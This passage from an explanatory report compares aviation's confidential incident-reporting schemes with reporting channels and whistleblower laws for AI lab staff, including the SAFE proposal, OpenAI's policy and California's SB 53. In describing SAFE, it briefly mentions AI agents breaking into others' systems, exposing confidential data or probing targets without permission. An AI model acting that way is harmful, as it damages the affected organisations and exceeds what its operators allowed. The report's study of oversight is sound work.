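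One remedy is to make the report vaguer, so that more people could have written it. In the table, 40 people at the hypothetical lab test the new model in some way, and 200 work on safety testing of any kind.

| What the outside body tells the lab | Possible authors | Chance of a random guess being right | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped the biological-weapons test on the new model | 6 | 1 in 6 | Nothing: it can run the test at once |
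| Staff skipped a safety test on the new model | 40 | 1 in 40 | It doesn't know which test to run |
| Staff have skipped a safety test this year | 200 | 1 in 200 | It doesn't know which model or test to check |

When CHIRP's staff can't disguise a report well enough to print it, they raise only the general issue in a newsletter editorial. Readers learn that a problem exists but don't get enough detail to investigate the particular case.

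Another remedy is to wait until other people have reported similar problems or the team has changed, but the lab may have released the model by then. The outside body could instead request the records of every safety test on the last ten models, which would hide the one that prompted the request. That preserves the detail but requires the lab's cooperation, since a body like CHIRP couldn't demand the records.

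None of these methods is safe enough for staff to use without asking the reporter. Staff should tell her how many people could have written the report and let her decide how much detail to release. If she decides the risk is too great, the lab will receive nothing.

### SAFE: companies report instead

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) avoids this problem by making organisations the reporters. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of SAFE for comment on 4 August 2026, written with help from Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, among others. Others besides Accascina have compared SAFE with ASRS. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example to learn from, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that an Nvidia vice president said SAFE is modelled on it.

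Members would include AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud providers and independent researchers. They would report cases in which an AI system breaks into somebody else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. The draft sets these deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, a detail that Cybersecurity Dive adds.
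- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

These rules would produce faster and more detailed reports than CHIRP's, because members must also preserve technical evidence such as the AI system's prompts and actions. But the engineer's skipped test would probably not count as an incident, and even if it did, her company would decide whether to report it. SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging facts.

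Writing in CircleID, Accascina mainly objects that SAFE lacks a public, non-commercial intermediary like NASA. SAFE would depend on the participating organisations, with governments only as "non-controlling observers". He also wants lessons to be public by default, and thinks the organisation that had the incident should not decide alone whether to publish them. CHIRP's example suggests that the intermediary could be a charity rather than a government agency, but it would still need funders other than the companies it receives reports about.

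A reader of Accascina's article objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without a report from the pilot, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to disclose. Accascina called this a "very good point" but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

SAFE does not appear to have started work. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still lists it as a request for comments, and no later launch has come to light. In September the alliance moved from Nvidia's leadership to the Linux Foundation. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the move as a step towards neutrality. It reduces one company's influence but does not create the public institution that Accascina wants. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it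 published the SAFE draft.

The US government has meanwhile begun to design its own reporting process. In October, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of working out how (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This process, too, is for labs to report to officials, not for employees to report in confidence.

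## Whether the aviation schemes would work in AI labs

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation. They call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator, but consider it unclear whether the FAA's schemes are a suitable model for AI. They exclude whistleblowing, so their doubts concern reports of harm and near misses.

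### Doubts from nine industries

Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems both help an industry learn and help the authorities hold people accountable, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer the details that others could learn from. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Aviation already separates them, with NASA collecting reports and the FAA enforcing the rules. A law that sent every lab employee's report straight to an enforcement agency would remove that separation and discourage employees from volunteering details.

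Competition is a harder problem. Airlines gain little by hiding a hazard such as a confusing taxiway from each other, but AI developers compete on the technology itself. They have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data that an investigator might need to explain a failure.

But rivalry has not stopped all sharing. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements at those companies. This is an industry body's view of its own programme, and the agreement covers information shared between companies, not reports from employees.

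AI also causes harm in more places than aviation does. The same model may give bad advice in a hospital, a bank and a school, and the people who notice won't work for its developer. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute reports. This is a good reason to give customers and the public their own channels, but a weak objection to a channel for lab staff, who can report what happens before release.

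Their last worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA works closely with airlines in its voluntary programmes, and a similar relationship with AI companies could make officials too lenient. The El Paso case, in which an FAA inspector had a conflict of interest, shows the danger is real. Wei and Heim also point to the lack of unions in AI, which matters more for ASAP than for ASRS or CHIRP.

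### The railways' version of ASRS

The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on ASRS. NASA runs it, so rail workers have the same trusted recipient as pilots. Yet by 2022 only 23 of about 800 railroad companies had joined. Wei and Heim add that some companies withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. Low membership may have contributed to that impression, since a scheme with few members collects few reports to learn from.

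C3RS shows that a respected operator and a promise of confidentiality are not enough to persuade companies to join. It is weaker evidence about employees, because the figure counts railroads, which vary enormously in size. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of rail workers the scheme covered in 2022 or how willing they were to report.

C3RS also differs from ASRS in that it needs the railroad to take part, much as ASAP needs the airline. A pilot can write to ASRS or CHIRP whether or not the airline approves. The railway experience is therefore a warning mainly for anyone who wants labs to set up ASAPs voluntarily. There are far fewer leading AI developers than railroads, so it would be easier to press each one to join, but a single refusal would leave a much larger gap in coverage.

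### What lab employees have now

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) gives staff an "Integrity Line" for spoken or written reports. Staff can answer follow-up questions through it while remaining anonymous. That largely meets CHIRP's objection to anonymous reports, though the manager of a small team might still guess who wrote one.

OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. When someone escalates a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI does not consider this a formal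 investigation.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Unlike an ASAP, it does not protect reporters from discipline for their own honest mistakes or give outsiders a role in the review. The company began rolling out a newer internal process in September, so some of these details may have changed.

OpenAI staff may also go to regulators, law enforcement agencies or Congress without telling the company. The outside authorities OpenAI describes do not include a charity like CHIRP, and the company treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. An engineer who gave such a charity the details of a failed test could be disciplined for doing so.

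Trade-secret law creates a similar obstacle. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover trade secrets in a report to a charity, or in a report to NASA about a near miss that broke no law. An AI version of CHIRP or ASRS would therefore need the labs' written consent, new legislation, or reports that leave the secrets out.

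Other companies disclose less about their channels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), graded by a panel of seven experts, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, out of nine leading developers, had published a whistleblowing policy. The panel gave credit for anonymous channels and coverage of AI-specific concerns, but even the best companies scored at or near zero on parts of the process such as investigation standards and quality assurance. Reviewers also thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns to reduce risks from AI.

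One disputed case shows why a written policy may not reassure people. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove, and that this in itself discourages the remaining staff from raising concerns.

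### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report it internally, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. Those employees may also go to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and the law forbids retaliation.

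SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the harm must arise in one of the ways the law lists. A model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives would probably not count, an example LawAI raised about an earlier draft. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

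But SB 53 also helps employees in a less obvious way. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Violating the framework is therefore illegal, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports illegal conduct to the government or to a suitable person in the company. If the published framework promises the biological-weapons test, that law protects the engineer who reports her manager's order to skip it. If only an unpublished internal policy requires the test, she may have to show that the danger is catastrophic and that her job includes managing such risks.

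New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Both states' general whistleblower laws already cover some dangers that are not illegal.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
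| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who assess or manage catastrophic risk | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California, general law | Employees in the state | Violations of any law or regulation |
| New York, general law | Employees in the state | Illegal conduct, or a specific and serious danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois, general law | Employees in the state | Activity that poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, among other things |
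| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former AI employees | Violations of law, or failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security |

The federal bill has made little progress. Six US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, presented it as a response to severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage employees from going to the government. In June 2026 Coons and Grassley offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

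That route soon became uncertain. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, reported on 18 September that a 50–46 vote had failed to bring the defence bill to the Senate floor. The Senate could still debate the bill, or it could negotiate with the House using only the Senate committee's text. The second option would probably leave out the amendment unless the negotiators added it.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill, even if it passed, could leave out two important groups: outside evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI law.

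### The case for legal protection first

Supporters of these laws have a different kind of failure in mind. Suppose a lab's engineers find in testing that a new model can help somebody make a biological weapon. They tell their managers, who understand the results and release the model anyway. The release is deliberate, so a confidential report would only tell management what it already knows. An engineer who objects needs someone outside the company with the power to intervene, and a way to reach them without losing her job.

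*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) shows that US law handled such a concern awkwardly before SB 53. The law in forty-four states can protect employees who speak up in the public interest, but courts have required them to identify a specific law that their employer broke. In 2024 OpenAI employees turned to securities law instead, arguing that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety promises. Employees of a company that had made no such promises could not have used that argument.

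Lab employees can have a lot to lose by reporting safety concerns. According to self-reported figures cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the US. Some states do not protect warnings that are part of a person's normal work, so a safety tester may have less protection than a colleague who found the problem by chance.

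Evidence from other industries suggests that these fears are reasonable. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and covering 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers. The ranges reflect missing information. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider.

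Cases with a dramatic sacking are more likely to become famous, so retaliation may be less common among whistleblowers in general. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose warnings achieved nothing. The move towards outsiders is more credible because, as Beri and Baker note, other research has found it too. They recommend an AI whistleblower office that accepts anonymous tips, gives advice and pays rewards out of the penalties. But all 30 cases concern wrongdoing, so they are poor evidence of what would persuade an engineer to admit an honest mistake.

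Aviation's experience also shows how slowly legal protection can work. The US law AIR21 forbids retaliation against people who raise air safety concerns with their employer or the government. According to Wilson and colleagues, the federal agency responsible took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Another three years passed before he gave a deposition, and he died by suicide on its third day. Wilson and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers move a case to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it within 180 days. That would be much faster, but a lab could still release several models in six months.

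Anti-retaliation law mostly helps people after an employer has punished them, whereas confidentiality, when it works, keeps the employer from knowing whom to punish.

The Boeing case also supports collecting reports in one place. Ten more employees went public after the death of another whistleblower, Joshua Dean. Wilson and colleagues observe that the whistleblowers had each seen hazards but did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them individually. A body like CHIRP could have connected their reports.

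### What whistleblower law misses

Most aviation safety reports are not accusations. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI engineer who catches her own mistake before release has no wrongdoing to report and usually no catastrophe to warn about.

Whistleblower law would not protect her much, because it covers the act of reporting but not the mistake she reports. Under the standard that Ganz and Koch recommend, an employer can defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A lab might argue that it disciplined her for skipping a test and would have done so however it found out. ASAP offers more protection because an accepted report generally covers the mistake as well.

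The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that, for companies, voluntary sharing of near misses and other minor events is generally better than mandatory reporting, because a broad legal duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage early warnings. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping any such duty narrow, since they would have to comply with it. The argument is still plausible, because a near miss is hard to define in law and easy for a company to overlook.

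A good confidential channel might also attract some of the more serious concerns. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise urgent problems, but who would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people go to the press because they lack an alternative.

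### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is partly about what will cause the next serious failure. Confidential reporting is the better defence against a mistake that nobody noticed, but if leaders knowingly accept a danger, employees need legal protection and an authority that can act. The public record contains many more disputes with management than admissions of error, but this is weak evidence of which is more common because honest mistakes rarely make the news.

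Pilots and AI lab employees also have to trust different recipients. Pilots trust NASA with their names, but NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. A state attorney general can take a company to court but may not understand a report about a failed evaluation, so Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical experts. Whether people report depends partly on whether they trust the recipient to protect their identity and to act. Wei and Heim cite research which found that fear of identification persists even in anonymous systems, and doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases.

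Finally, they differ over whether companies would take part voluntarily. Experience on the railways suggests that many would not, while the Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows that leading AI developers will share some information without being required to. Compulsion can work if the rules are precise. Wei and Heim describe research on state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

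A law can require companies to set up a reporting program while leaving employees free to decide whether to use it. SB 53 already does this by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel. Lawmakers could also require an ASAP-style committee with an outside member, but it would be harder to make a reluctant company tell that member everything, or to persuade its staff that reporting was safe.
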